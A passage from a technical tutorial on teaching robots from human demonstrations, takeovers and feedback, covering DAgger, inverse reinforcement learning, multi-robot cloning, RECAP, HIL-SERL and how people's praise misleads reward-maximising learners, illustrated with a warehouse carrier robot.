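The teacher can also take some of the actions in step 2, which stops a poor early policy from filling the data with situations a better one would never reach. In the Mario game, the best version halved the teacher's share of control each round, but it travelled only slightly further per stage (3,030) than a version that gave the learner full control after the first round (2,980).

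The bound for a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations it creates for itself is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the same figures as before give 0.1 instead of 10, up to a constant, provided DAgger runs for enough rounds.

The hundredfold difference assumes that mistakes are recoverable and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 in both cases. If the carrier can tip a box of glasses onto the floor, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger's advantage disappears. Also, $\varepsilon$ measures errors in the teacher's situations for cloning but in the learner's situations for DAgger. The learner's situations are more varied, so reaching the same error rate may take a lot more teaching.

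The practical gains can still be large. In the racing game, the person labelled about one lap of images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. *DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) compared two learners on a simulated humanoid robot. One trained on 800 clean demonstrations, and the other on 200 clean demonstrations and 600 recoveries, in which the teacher took over from a point in one of the learner's failed attempts and completed the task. The learner with recoveries picked up an object in 54% of 100 trials, while the other never did. When the robot had to walk to the object first, the figures were 18% and 0%. The gains were smaller for pressing a button (69% against 57%) and opening a drawer (60% against 54%). The teacher was a trained policy, so it could resume from any awkward pose on demand, which a person could not easily do.

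DAgger can only fix failures that come from unfamiliar situations. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), cloned agents scored 0% on two tasks that required tracking animals in recordings. They still scored 0% after DAgger and placed no markers in 60 test runs, because the tasks were too difficult for the learner. A trainer can often spot such failures in advance by testing the learner on demonstrations held out of training. If it predicts the teacher's actions poorly even on these, the problem lies in the data, the state or the model, and more rounds of DAgger are unlikely to help.

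The same remedy applies to software agents built on language models, because they also act on the results of their own earlier actions. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts DAgger to them. Step 3 is the weak point when the teacher is human. People find it hard to say how they would steer a vehicle that isn't responding to them, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the teacher's makes the system oscillate. Many trainers therefore let the person decide when to take over, which is a form of coaching.

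### Recovering a reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to find a reward that would explain the teacher's actions, then trains a policy to maximise it. A typical method starts with a guess at the reward, works out how an agent would behave under that guess, compares this behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference, repeating these steps until the two match. Many versions use the exponential choice formula to allow for the teacher's mistakes.

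Several rewards usually fit the same recordings. If every recording shows the carrier driving from cell 0 to cell 4, "reach cell 4" and "keep moving right" fit equally well. They lead to different behavior only if someone extends the aisle to cell 6. A carrier following the first reward would then stop at the bench in cell 4, while one following the second would drive past it. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every action equally good. A demonstration that starts in cell 6 and moves left to the bench would rule out "keep moving right", which is another reason to vary the starting positions.

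The extra work is worthwhile when the goal will stay the same but the conditions will differ from those in the teacher's demonstrations. A carrier that has learned "reach cell 4" can plan a route around a new obstacle or from a new starting point, while a cloned carrier has only the actions that suited the old layout. A robot with different wheels could also use the reward, even if it could not use the recorded motor commands. And a person can inspect a simple reward and notice that it is wrong before the robot acts on it.

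The drawback of inverse reinforcement learning is that the learner needs a simulator or a safe place to practise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that without this practice, its errors can grow exponentially, as they can with cloning. If the aisle will not change and the carrier cannot practise safely, cloning with a few rounds of correction is the better choice.

In a related method, generative adversarial imitation learning, the learner still practises, but the method doesn't produce a readable reward. It trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's situations and actions from the learner's. The learner receives more reward when the discriminator scores its behaviour as more like the teacher's.

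### One person, several robots

Most methods for teaching a team assume that someone can demonstrate for all its members at once. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tried this in *R2BC* with three small robots and two game controllers. The demonstrator had to manage three joysticks, and often attended to only one or two robots or laid the controllers on a flat surface and worked the sticks with both hands.

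The robots may also need to exchange information. In *FireCommander*, a simulated firefighting task, some robots can detect fires and the others can put them out, but none can do both. A demonstrator would normally have to choose each robot's moves and what it should transmit to the others.

*Mixed-Initiative Multiagent Apprenticeship Learning for Human Training of Robot Teams* (Seraj, Xiong and colleagues) presents MixTURE, in which a person demonstrates only the moves and the robots learn their own messages while practising in simulation. MixTURE combines cloning with adversarial imitation, using one discriminator per robot. Each message is a list of numbers, which training adjusts to help the team imitate the demonstrations. An additional network reconstructs each robot's outgoing message from the team's actions and the messages that the robot received, which encourages the robot to send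 similar messages in similar circumstances.

They first tested MixTURE on demonstrations produced by a program. The table shows the average number of steps that teams of six robots took to finish each task at medium difficulty. In the other two tasks, robots search for prey, and in one of those tasks a different kind of robot has to capture it. An average near 80 means the team almost never finished.

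| Method | Find the prey | Find and capture the prey | *FireCommander* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixTURE | 13.2 | 17.3 | 34.8 |
| Cloning, with learned messages | 21.3 | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial imitation, with demonstrated messages | 20.4 | 44.8 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial imitation, without messages | 60.4 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 17.9 | 56.0 | 79.1 |

55 people, recruited on a university campus, each played six rounds of *FireCommander*, two at each of three difficulty levels. In one they chose only moves, and in the other they chose both moves and messages. When they chose only moves, they rated their workload 44% lower and usability 46% higher, scored higher, and needed less time per step. When Seraj and colleagues trained on these recordings, MixTURE learned the task, but adversarial imitation with the human messages did not.

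The workload result is convincing because every participant tried both conditions. The comparison between the algorithms is harder to interpret because they differed in training data as well as method. MixTURE trained on the recordings without messages, and its competitor trained on the recordings with them. Bad human messages cannot fully explain the competitor's failure, because it also failed at *FireCommander* when a program supplied the messages. MixTURE also has a drawback for mixed groups, because its messages are lists of numbers, which a person working beside the robots cannot read.

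In round-robin behaviour cloning (R2BC), the person has to control only one robot at a time. They drive it for a whole run while the others follow their current policies, then move on to the next robot. Each robot clones only the behaviour in its own recordings, and all the robots retrain at regular intervals. In the aisle, the packer would drive the carrier while the second robot drove itself, then drive the second robot while the carrier drove itself.

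Mattson and colleagues compared R2BC with joint cloning on four simulated tasks for two or three robots: reaching separate goals, lifting a package on a beam, steering a ball through a narrow corridor and pushing a heavy package. A trained policy stood in for the teacher. R2BC did as well as joint cloning or better on every task, even though joint cloning received near-perfect demonstrations for the whole team at once. This is probably because half-trained partners often get in the way, so R2BC's recordings include recoveries that are missing from demonstrations of perfect teamwork. Results were unreliable when the partners stood still or moved at random during recording.

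For the physical test, members of the research team recorded 240 demonstrations per method for each of two tasks in simulation, then transferred the learned policies to three small wheeled robots. Without human help, robots trained with R2BC pushed a block 5.9 times as far towards its goal as those trained with joint cloning. They also scored 3.25 times as high at reaching separate goals, but with only five starting layouts this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The difference became significant when a supervisor could take control of one stuck robot for three seconds. No outside participants have tested whether R2BC is easy to use, so there is much less evidence about human teachers for R2BC than for MixTURE.

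R2BC's early recordings also go out of date as the partners improve. If the trainer sees robots allow for mistakes that their partners no longer make, the trainer should give those recordings less weight.

Cloned robots rarely outperform their teacher, but they can if the task also has a reward. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026) started with R2BC policies and let the robots practise. At each step, each robot's cloned policy proposes one action and a policy learning from the reward proposes another. The team then takes the combination with the highest estimated value, using an estimate that is also learned. On the lifting task, a programmed teacher succeeded in 37% of runs, the cloned team in 29%, and the team after practice in 42%. The method also worked on the corridor task with demonstrations from a person, though that person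 was one of the researchers. Only 13 of the 24 recorded runs reached the goal. Practice raised the cloned team's score from −143 to −88, where −200 is the worst possible.

### Demonstrators of differing skill

Human-Agent Transfer, the method behind Taylor and colleagues' result with simulated soccer robots, also uses demonstrations as a starting point. A person plays a few short games in which three players keep the ball away from two opponents. A program summarises the recording as a list of rules, such as when to hold the ball and when to pass. The agent then learns by trial and error, using the rules as advice. It can add a bonus to the value of the action that matches the rules, treat "follow the rules" as one extra action, or follow the rules often at first and less often later.

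All three ways of using the rules significantly improved on learning without demonstrations. The method suits demonstrators whose skill varies, because training on the task reward can correct a weak player's mistakes. If the task has no reward, the trainer has to deal with weak demonstrations before training, most obviously by removing them.

Removing failed runs seems to help. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) took 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of a robot arm moving a can, along with 10 good ones as a reference. They scored each recording by how closely its effect on the model's parameters resembled that of the reference recordings. Training on the top-scoring half gave better policies than training on everything.

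The evidence for filtering successful runs is much weaker. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 300 successful recordings per task, made by six people at three skill levels. They trained policies on subsets chosen by various quality scores, on random subsets of the same size and on all the data. For a task called *square*, training on the shortest half of the recordings gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. No filtered subset was significantly better than the full data in the main comparisons, although the uncertainty leaves room for a modest gain.

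Some filters made performance much worse. When one designed to select varied recordings kept a quarter of them, success on *square* fell to 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. Of the 75 recordings it kept, 51 came from the least skilled people and two from the most skilled, presumably because clumsy movements differ from one another more than good ones do.

In *Learning from the Best* (2026), a filter for smooth movement raised success on a two-armed task by 16% while keeping only 50 of 300 recordings. Xu and colleagues found that a similar smoothness score did no better than random selection on *square* when it kept a quarter of the data. The benefit probably depends on the task and the model, so I would start with all the successful recordings and test any filter against that baseline.

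### How bad demonstrations show themselves

A long recording is a warning sign of poor quality, and length is easy to measure. In Xu and colleagues' data, 60 of the 75 shortest recordings for *square* came from the most skilled people and three from the least skilled. More elaborate scores may add little. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks recordings by the spectral power of their movements, but when Xu and colleagues analysed a score of this type, it put the recordings in almost the same order as length did. Length is only comparable between recordings with the same start and goal, and a long recording may show a careful recovery that the learner needs.

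If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error will steer between the two routes and into the obstacle. R2BC trains policies this way, and Mattson lists its need for consistent demonstrations as a limitation. To avoid this, the demonstrators can agree on one route, or the trainer can use a model that represents both, such as a diffusion policy.

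Other problems appear only after training:

| What the trainer sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The learner predicts unseen recordings well but fails when it does the task | The teacher never visited the situations that the learner creates | Collect recoveries, with DAgger or takeovers |
| The learner also predicts unseen recordings badly | Missing information, inconsistent teachers or too weak a model | Compare what the teacher and the learner could observe |
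| More recordings bring no improvement | The recordings are nearly identical | Vary the starting positions and the partners' behaviour |
| The learner hesitates where nothing is in the way | The teacher was reacting to something the learner cannot observe | Add it to the state, or record again from the learner's view |
| The learner gets stuck in the same place every time | No recording starts from there | Start new demonstrations at that place |

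To check whether one person's recordings do harm, the trainer can train without them, train again without the same number of randomly chosen recordings, and compare the results. This takes several training runs and a test fixed in advance. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, keeping only the shortest three quarters of the recordings appeared to raise the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they changed how they chose and tested the final policies, using the same three training seeds, the gain became a loss of one percentage point.

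## Coaching an agent while it practises

When the carrier stops nose to nose with the second robot, the packer can coach it by taking the controls, backing it out and letting it continue. The recording then shows a recovery from a mistake the carrier actually made. The packer only has to drive, rather than label the situation afterwards as in DAgger.

The simplest version of this kind of coaching is human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot learns to copy only the person's actions. The *Coaching by Demonstration* project compares this to how people teach colleagues, with a few demonstrations followed by occasional corrections during practice.

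When a person takes over from a robot, their actions show what to do in that situation, and the takeover itself shows that they no longer trusted what the robot was doing. HG-DAgger uses only the person's actions. Several of the methods below also use the timing of the takeover, or what the robot did before and after it.

### Who decides when to step in

With HG-DAgger, the person has to watch all the time. The alternative is to let the robot ask for help, or to write a rule that triggers the takeover. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the supervisor's burden as

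$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per run, $L$ is the number of steps lost in switching control, and $I$ is the number of steps the person drives per takeover.

With ThriftyDAgger, the robot decides when to ask its supervisor for help. It trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and asks when they disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. It also asks when a learned estimate of its chance of success is low. The supervisor sets how often the robot may ask, such as on 1% of steps, and the software chooses the thresholds for disagreement and estimated success to match.

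In a simulated task, a robot arm had to thread a ring over a peg. ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 steps of human driving per successful training run, while HG-DAgger needed 1.49 takeovers and 20.3 steps. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch takes more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out the time the person spends watching the robot drive, which was another 97 steps in an HG-DAgger run. If a step of watching is even a quarter as tiring as a step of driving, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden no matter how quick the switch is.

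After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain cloning. When a physical robot routed a cable, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

A robot that calls for help when it needs it can fail to call when it does not detect its own errors. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from a driving simulator. A trigger based on disagreement did not call for help when the car in front suddenly turned, and it kept calling for help on a bend that the agent already handled well.

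Their own method trains a network to predict when the expert would step in. The network learns to score the expert's action −1 and the agent's action +1 if it differs too much from the expert's. The agent asks for help when its action's score is in the top 5% of those it has seen. With 2,000 steps of expert time, their agent completed 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger.

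That comparison counts a step of watching as equal to a step of driving. The HG-DAgger agent therefore practised for only 2,000 steps, while the other agent practised for 7,700. If watching is easier than driving, a fair comparison would have given the HG-DAgger agent more practice. The expert was also a trained program, which never looks away or reacts late as a person might.

For self-driving cars, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses a rule that hands control to the expert when emergency braking would no longer prevent a crash but another manoeuvre still could.

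| Who triggers the takeover | Cost in attention | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Constant watching | Those that happen when the person is distracted or slow |
| The robot | Interruptions, and time to understand the situation | Those it makes confidently |
| A rule | Little, once someone has written it | Any that the rule does not describe |

The packer should decide when to intervene at first, while the carrier robot makes frequent mistakes that nobody can list in advance. A rule that stops the robot before a collision is also useful from the start. Requests for help from the robot become more useful once it works for long stretches without a mistake, or when one coach has several robots to watch.

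### RECAP: learning from takeovers and practice together

HG-DAgger does not learn from anything the robot does by itself, including its successful runs. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, introduced a method called RECAP that learns from those runs too. π∗0.6 is also the name of the company's vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces motor commands.

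The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then on demonstrations of the task it is to practise. The practice goes as follows:

1. **Run the robot.** It attempts the task, often hundreds of times.
2. **Label the outcomes.** A person marks each run as a success or a failure. The task reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed run.
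3. **Record takeovers.** In some of the runs, an expert watches and takes control to prevent or repair a mistake.
4. **Train a value function.** A separate network learns from all the runs so far to predict the remaining reward. In a run that is going to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left.
5. **Mark each action.** The software estimates the action's advantage and marks it "positive" if it exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise.
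6. **Train the policy on everything.** The mark is part of the input, as a few words of text after the instruction. When the robot is later put to work, its input always contains the positive mark.

The advantage compares the value function's predictions at two moments, $N$ steps apart:

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Amin and colleagues used $N = 50$ during practice, but $N = 1$ is enough to show the idea with the carrier. Suppose the carrier hesitates a lot, so the value function predicts 6 more steps from cell 1, 4 from cell 2 and 2 from cell 3. Moving forward from cell 2 has an advantage of $-1 - 2 + 4 = +1$, while waiting has −1 and moving back has −3. With a threshold of 0, only moving forward gets the positive mark.

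Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they raised it so that only about 10% counted.

Actions from a takeover always get the positive mark, whatever the value function predicts. If the packer backs the carrier out of cell 2 to let the second robot through, that action gets the positive mark despite its estimate of −3. This is sensible when the packer knows something that the value function does not reflect.

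#### Why keep the poor data?

Suppose the recordings from cell 2 contain 50% forward moves, 40% waits and 10% backward moves, and that 80%, 10% and 0% of these have the positive mark. A policy that has learned the data perfectly will respond to the positive mark by moving forward with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

Without the mark, it would move forward only half the time. In this small example, deleting all the negative actions would give the same 0.91. They may still be worth keeping because a large network shares what it learns across situations. A clumsy attempt to fold a shirt still shows how cloth moves, and the mark lets the network learn from it without copying the clumsiness. Deleting whole failed runs would also lose any good stretches in them.

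### What RECAP achieved, and what the takeovers contributed

Amin and colleagues measured success and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final models with versions that had trained on demonstrations but not yet practised.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 autonomous runs in each of two rounds | Throughput up by about 50% |
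| Fold varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous runs and 287 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 autonomous runs and 429 with takeovers | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box in a factory | 600 seconds | 600 autonomous runs and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after the first round, then reached about double |

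The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. One made espresso for 13 hours without a break. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues tried two established methods on the same data, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions in proportion to how good they seem. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and barely improved on the model that had not practised.

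The T-shirt task is the clearest evidence of what practice alone can do, because it used no takeovers. Most of the gain was in speed. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster.

We don't know how much the takeovers contributed, because on the tasks with the largest gains the robot learned from takeovers and practice together, and Amin and colleagues did not train a version without the takeovers. They argue that takeovers mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find on its own, while practice improves details such as speed. This is plausible and fits the T-shirt result, but they did not test it.

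A further experiment leaves the question open. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to fold the collar face down. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to practice alone, "without any intervention data". However, the appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same experiment, so practice alone may not explain the result.

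### How far to trust the marks

RECAP assumes that experts always correct the robot well when they take over. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. According to a reference value function, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. RECAP would have marked all of these corrections as positive. A single action can look poor and still be part of a good recovery, so these figures may understate how useful the takeovers were. They are still a reason to check takeovers before treating them as correct. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that takeovers are a mixture of good and bad, because humanoid robots are hard to control remotely.

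In a team, a good correction to one member can also be a response to another member's behaviour. If the second robot drives into the aisle out of turn and the packer pulls the carrier back, RECAP labels moving back as good behaviour for the carrier. A carrier that cannot detect the second robot will then learn to retreat even when the aisle is empty.

In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise how RECAP marks the robot's own actions. The advantage is the difference between two uncertain predictions, so a small error in either can move it across the threshold and reverse the mark. In the carrier example, moving forward had an advantage of +1. If the value function wrongly predicted 3.2 more steps from cell 3 instead of 2, the advantage would be −0.2 and the best action would be marked negative.

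Their other criticism is that the mark enters as text, so it has to pass through the part of the model that processes language before it reaches the part that produces movements. By then it may have little effect on what the robot does.

ALIGN replaces both steps. A classifier predicts the mark directly from two camera images. The mark then goes into every layer of the part that produces movements. Wang and colleagues tested this on stacking bowls and hanging a key. For each task, they used 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that included deliberate failed attempts and retries.

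| Training method | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, without marks | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Thresholded marks in the text, as in π∗0.6 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Marks from the classifier, in the text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN: marks from the classifier, in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials. ALIGN succeeded much more often than the π∗0.6-style version, with 27 successes against 15 for the bowls and 17 against 8 for the key. The differences from one version to the next are too small to show that each change helps by itself, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

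Their criticism applies only to RECAP's marks. The experiment had no takeovers and no rounds of practice, and the π∗0.6-style version was their own reconstruction, trained on far less data than the original. ALIGN's classifier also has a weakness, because it learns from ordinary demonstrations that a later image means progress and never sees a labelled example of a bad action. A trainer who uses RECAP can still learn from ALIGN to check the marks. Before training the policy, it is worth labelling a few runs by hand and checking how often the marks agree with those labels. After training, the trainer can switch the mark to "negative" and see whether the robot behaves differently.

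### HIL-SERL: letting the task reward judge the coach

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which human takeovers give the robot examples to try and the task reward determines which ones it keeps, so no one has to judge whether a takeover was good.

The operator first collects about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes around five minutes, and uses them to train a classifier that gives a reward only when the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise while the operator corrects it with a 3D mouse.

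The robot learns continuously from two stores of data, one for practice and one for demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from each. The robot's own actions go into the practice store, while the coach's takeovers go into both, so the robot trains on them more often. The robot still estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow, and it can abandon the coach's way of doing something if it finds a better one.

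Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train robots on tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling furniture and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. Nearly all the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took 6. The robots then succeeded in all 100 test trials of every individual task. Robots trained only to imitate averaged 49.7% across twelve tasks. On ten of these, they were trained with HG-DAgger, using similar amounts of practice and human correction, and averaged about 54%. On the other two, they had demonstrations but no takeovers. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitating robots.

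Unlike the RECAP experiments, those by Luo and colleagues included a test in which nobody took over to correct the robot. It received 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell from 100% to 48% for inserting the memory card and to 0% for assembling a car dashboard. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, but a person can hardly intervene in such a quick movement. Corrections therefore seem to matter most when a task requires constant small adjustments.

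HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task that takes seconds, and it needs a reward that a camera can detect. RECAP uses batches of recorded runs to adapt a large general model to tasks that take minutes. Nobody has compared them on the same task under the same conditions, so HIL-SERL's 100% success rate does not show that it is the better method.

HIL-SERL works best with short, specific corrections. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. Because rewards then follow situations the robot could not yet have handled alone, it overestimates the value of those situations and its training becomes unstable.

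### Correcting a running robot by voice

Taking over requires a controller and some skill. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the coach talks to the robot instead. The robot has two policies. Every four seconds, the high-level policy chooses an instruction in words based on the scene, such as "pick up the bag". The low-level policy turns the instruction into movements.

When the robot makes a mistake, the coach says "stop" and then gives a better instruction, such as "move to the left". The coach's instruction temporarily replaces the high-level policy's, so the robot responds straight away. The system saves the correction with the camera images and later uses both to train the high-level policy, leaving the low-level policy unchanged.

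The coaches had no background in robotics or computer science. The table shows the increase in success rate in percentage points. It gives a range because Shi and colleagues scored several stages of each task over 20 trials.

| Task | While a person gave corrections | Alone, after training on the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pack three objects into a bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Prepare a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
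| Clean a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

After training, the robot began to correct itself, for example by telling itself to open the gripper wider before trying to grasp an object again.

This method can only teach the robot to choose better among things it can already do. If the low-level policy cannot grasp a tape holder, no instruction will help. Success was far from perfect even when a person gave the instructions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress requires a better low-level policy. If the robot keeps trying and failing to follow an instruction, the coach should record demonstrations of that skill instead of repeating the instruction.

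### Signs that the coaching is failing

**Takeovers do not always become rarer.** The share of time under human control eventually fell to 0% in HIL-SERL, but it did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger. *I3L* (2026) tracks the number of takeovers per run, the share of time they fill and how long they last. Fewer takeovers do not necessarily mean less human control. If a 100-second run goes from six 5-second takeovers to two 15-second ones, the coach still controls the agent 30% of the time.

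A falling number of interventions can also mean that the coach has become more tolerant. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that people step in when recent errors add up to more than a personal threshold. A tired packer's threshold may rise over an afternoon, and the carrier would then seem to improve without having learned anything.

**Experts take over too late.** The recording then includes the robot's error as well as the expert's correction, but only the correction demonstrates what the robot should do. Shi and colleagues found a related problem in their demonstrations, where operators sometimes made mistakes and then recovered. They gave the operators one foot pedal for new instructions and another for corrections, so that the software could remove the stretch before each correction. RECAP keeps the error and marks it, but its 50-step look-ahead can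 reach into the takeover, so the robot's last bad actions may get credit for the expert's correction.

A coach has to let the robot get into some trouble before showing it how to recover, because an immediate takeover is just another demonstration. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) compared six moments for taking over as a robot opened a drawer, with the same amount of expert data for each. Robots trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 78% for those trained on takeovers at step 80. The best moment will differ from task to task.

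If a mistake could damage something, the coach can give feedback on the robot's plans instead of its actions. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the robot's predicted movement and can take over before it happens. The software keeps the rejected plan and trains the robot to prefer the operator's correction to it.

The coach can also hand back control too late. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that the recording then continues into situations the robot already handles, which dilutes the correction. Its software returns control automatically once the robot is back in a familiar situation.

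**The robot depends on the coach.** In the ring-and-peg task, robots trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in all 20 trials when a person could help and in 57 of 100 when nobody could. A trainer who saw only the first result would think the robot was ready. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends counting any run in which a person took over as assisted, even if the robot finished it alone. The log should show who was in control at each moment, what triggered the takeover, what the robot proposed, what it did and how the run ended.

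The trainer should therefore stop the coaching at regular intervals and test the robot with nobody at the controls. Any improvement might come from the extra training itself rather than from the takeovers. *FailPoint-X* (2026) controls for this by training a second copy of the policy on the old demonstrations for the same number of updates. It then starts both copies from recorded failures that neither has trained on, and checks that they can still do the ordinary task.

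## Interpreting human praise and blame

A packer whose hands are full can't take the carrier's controls but can still say "good" or "no". The software turns the word into a number, usually +1 or −1. To interpret the number, it needs a feedback model, which is an assumption about how the teacher's feedback depends on what the teacher wants.

Suppose the carrier steps right from cell 2 and the packer says "good". The carrier could treat the word as a reward and try to collect as many as possible. It could also treat it as a label, meaning that stepping right was the correct action in cell 2, or as a comparison, meaning that stepping right was better than what the carrier usually does there. All three interpretations would make the carrier step right more often, so the choice between them would hardly matter if this were its only decision. It matters when decisions follow one another or the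 carrier improves.

### Why praise makes a poor reward

Suppose the packer praises every step to the right and stays silent when the carrier steps left. The software adds 0.3 to the task reward for each word of praise. From cell 2, delivering the box takes two steps and earns

$$0.3 + 0.9 \times (0.3 + 1) = 1.47$$

Shuttling between cells 2 and 3 earns praise on every other step, for ever:

$$0.3 \times (1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.81} \approx 1.58$$

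A carrier that maximises reward will therefore never deliver the box, although the packer praised only correct moves. Even in cell 3, one step from the bench, turning back is worth more than delivering (1.42 versus 1.30).

Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. It disappears if the carrier cares less about the future. With a discount factor of 0.85, shuttling is worth 1.08 and delivering about 1.4. A penalty of 0.03 from the packer for each step left would also be enough to remove it, but people don't calculate this while packing boxes. A theorem about reward shaping identifies a form of extra reward that can't create such cycles, but spontaneous praise rarely takes that form.

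Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the same problem "positive circuits". They found it in agents that weight future rewards heavily, and traced it to people's tendency to give more positive signals than negative ones.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Social is special* that a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box may keep trying after the mother leaves. A learner rewarded only by the encouragement would stop. Likewise, if praise is the carrier's only reward, nothing rewards it for delivering once the packer goes home.

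### How people use praise

People might avoid these cycles instinctively, which would make it safe to treat praise as a reward. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people online to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each of 24 dogs made one move, and together they covered every possible move on a nine-tile grid. Participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

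The researchers then added up each person's responses over a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that wanted treats would have kept repeating the loop forever.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller analysis of these data and reports new experiments. Participants seem to have understood that the loop would appeal to a dog, because 35 of 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response. Whether the responses were physical or spoken also made little difference. Among 80 more people, 36 of the 40 whose scale had only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, produced positive cycles, as did 35 of the 40 whose scale had only spoken ones.

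In other experiments, participants trained a single dog that improved over several days regardless of what they did. Praise for correct steps shrank but did not disappear. After two perfect days, 37 people still gave the loop an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days, a different group of 41 gave it an average of +0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although they still praised correct steps along the path.

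In the most direct test, the virtual learners actually responded to feedback. The learners were dogs in two versions of the experiment and a four-year-old boy in the third, and each version had 180 participants. Some learners maximised the feedback they received, while others used it to infer which policy the teacher had in mind. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much better at teaching the whole task to the learners that inferred a policy. The feedback-maximising learners often stayed on the path collecting praise without reaching the goal, and participants did not reduce their praise when this happened. A simulated teacher that mainly rewarded reaching the goal could train every kind of learner, so the failures came from the way people praised.

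This is strong evidence against treating praise as a reward, but weaker evidence that praise is a label on an action. In the experiment with single moves, only 15 of the 39 people consistently praised correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the rest. A packer who teaches this way says "good" whenever the carrier is somewhere harmless, and a carrier that treats the word as a label may learn that a harmless step is the correct one.

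#### Teachers who guide, encourage and adapt

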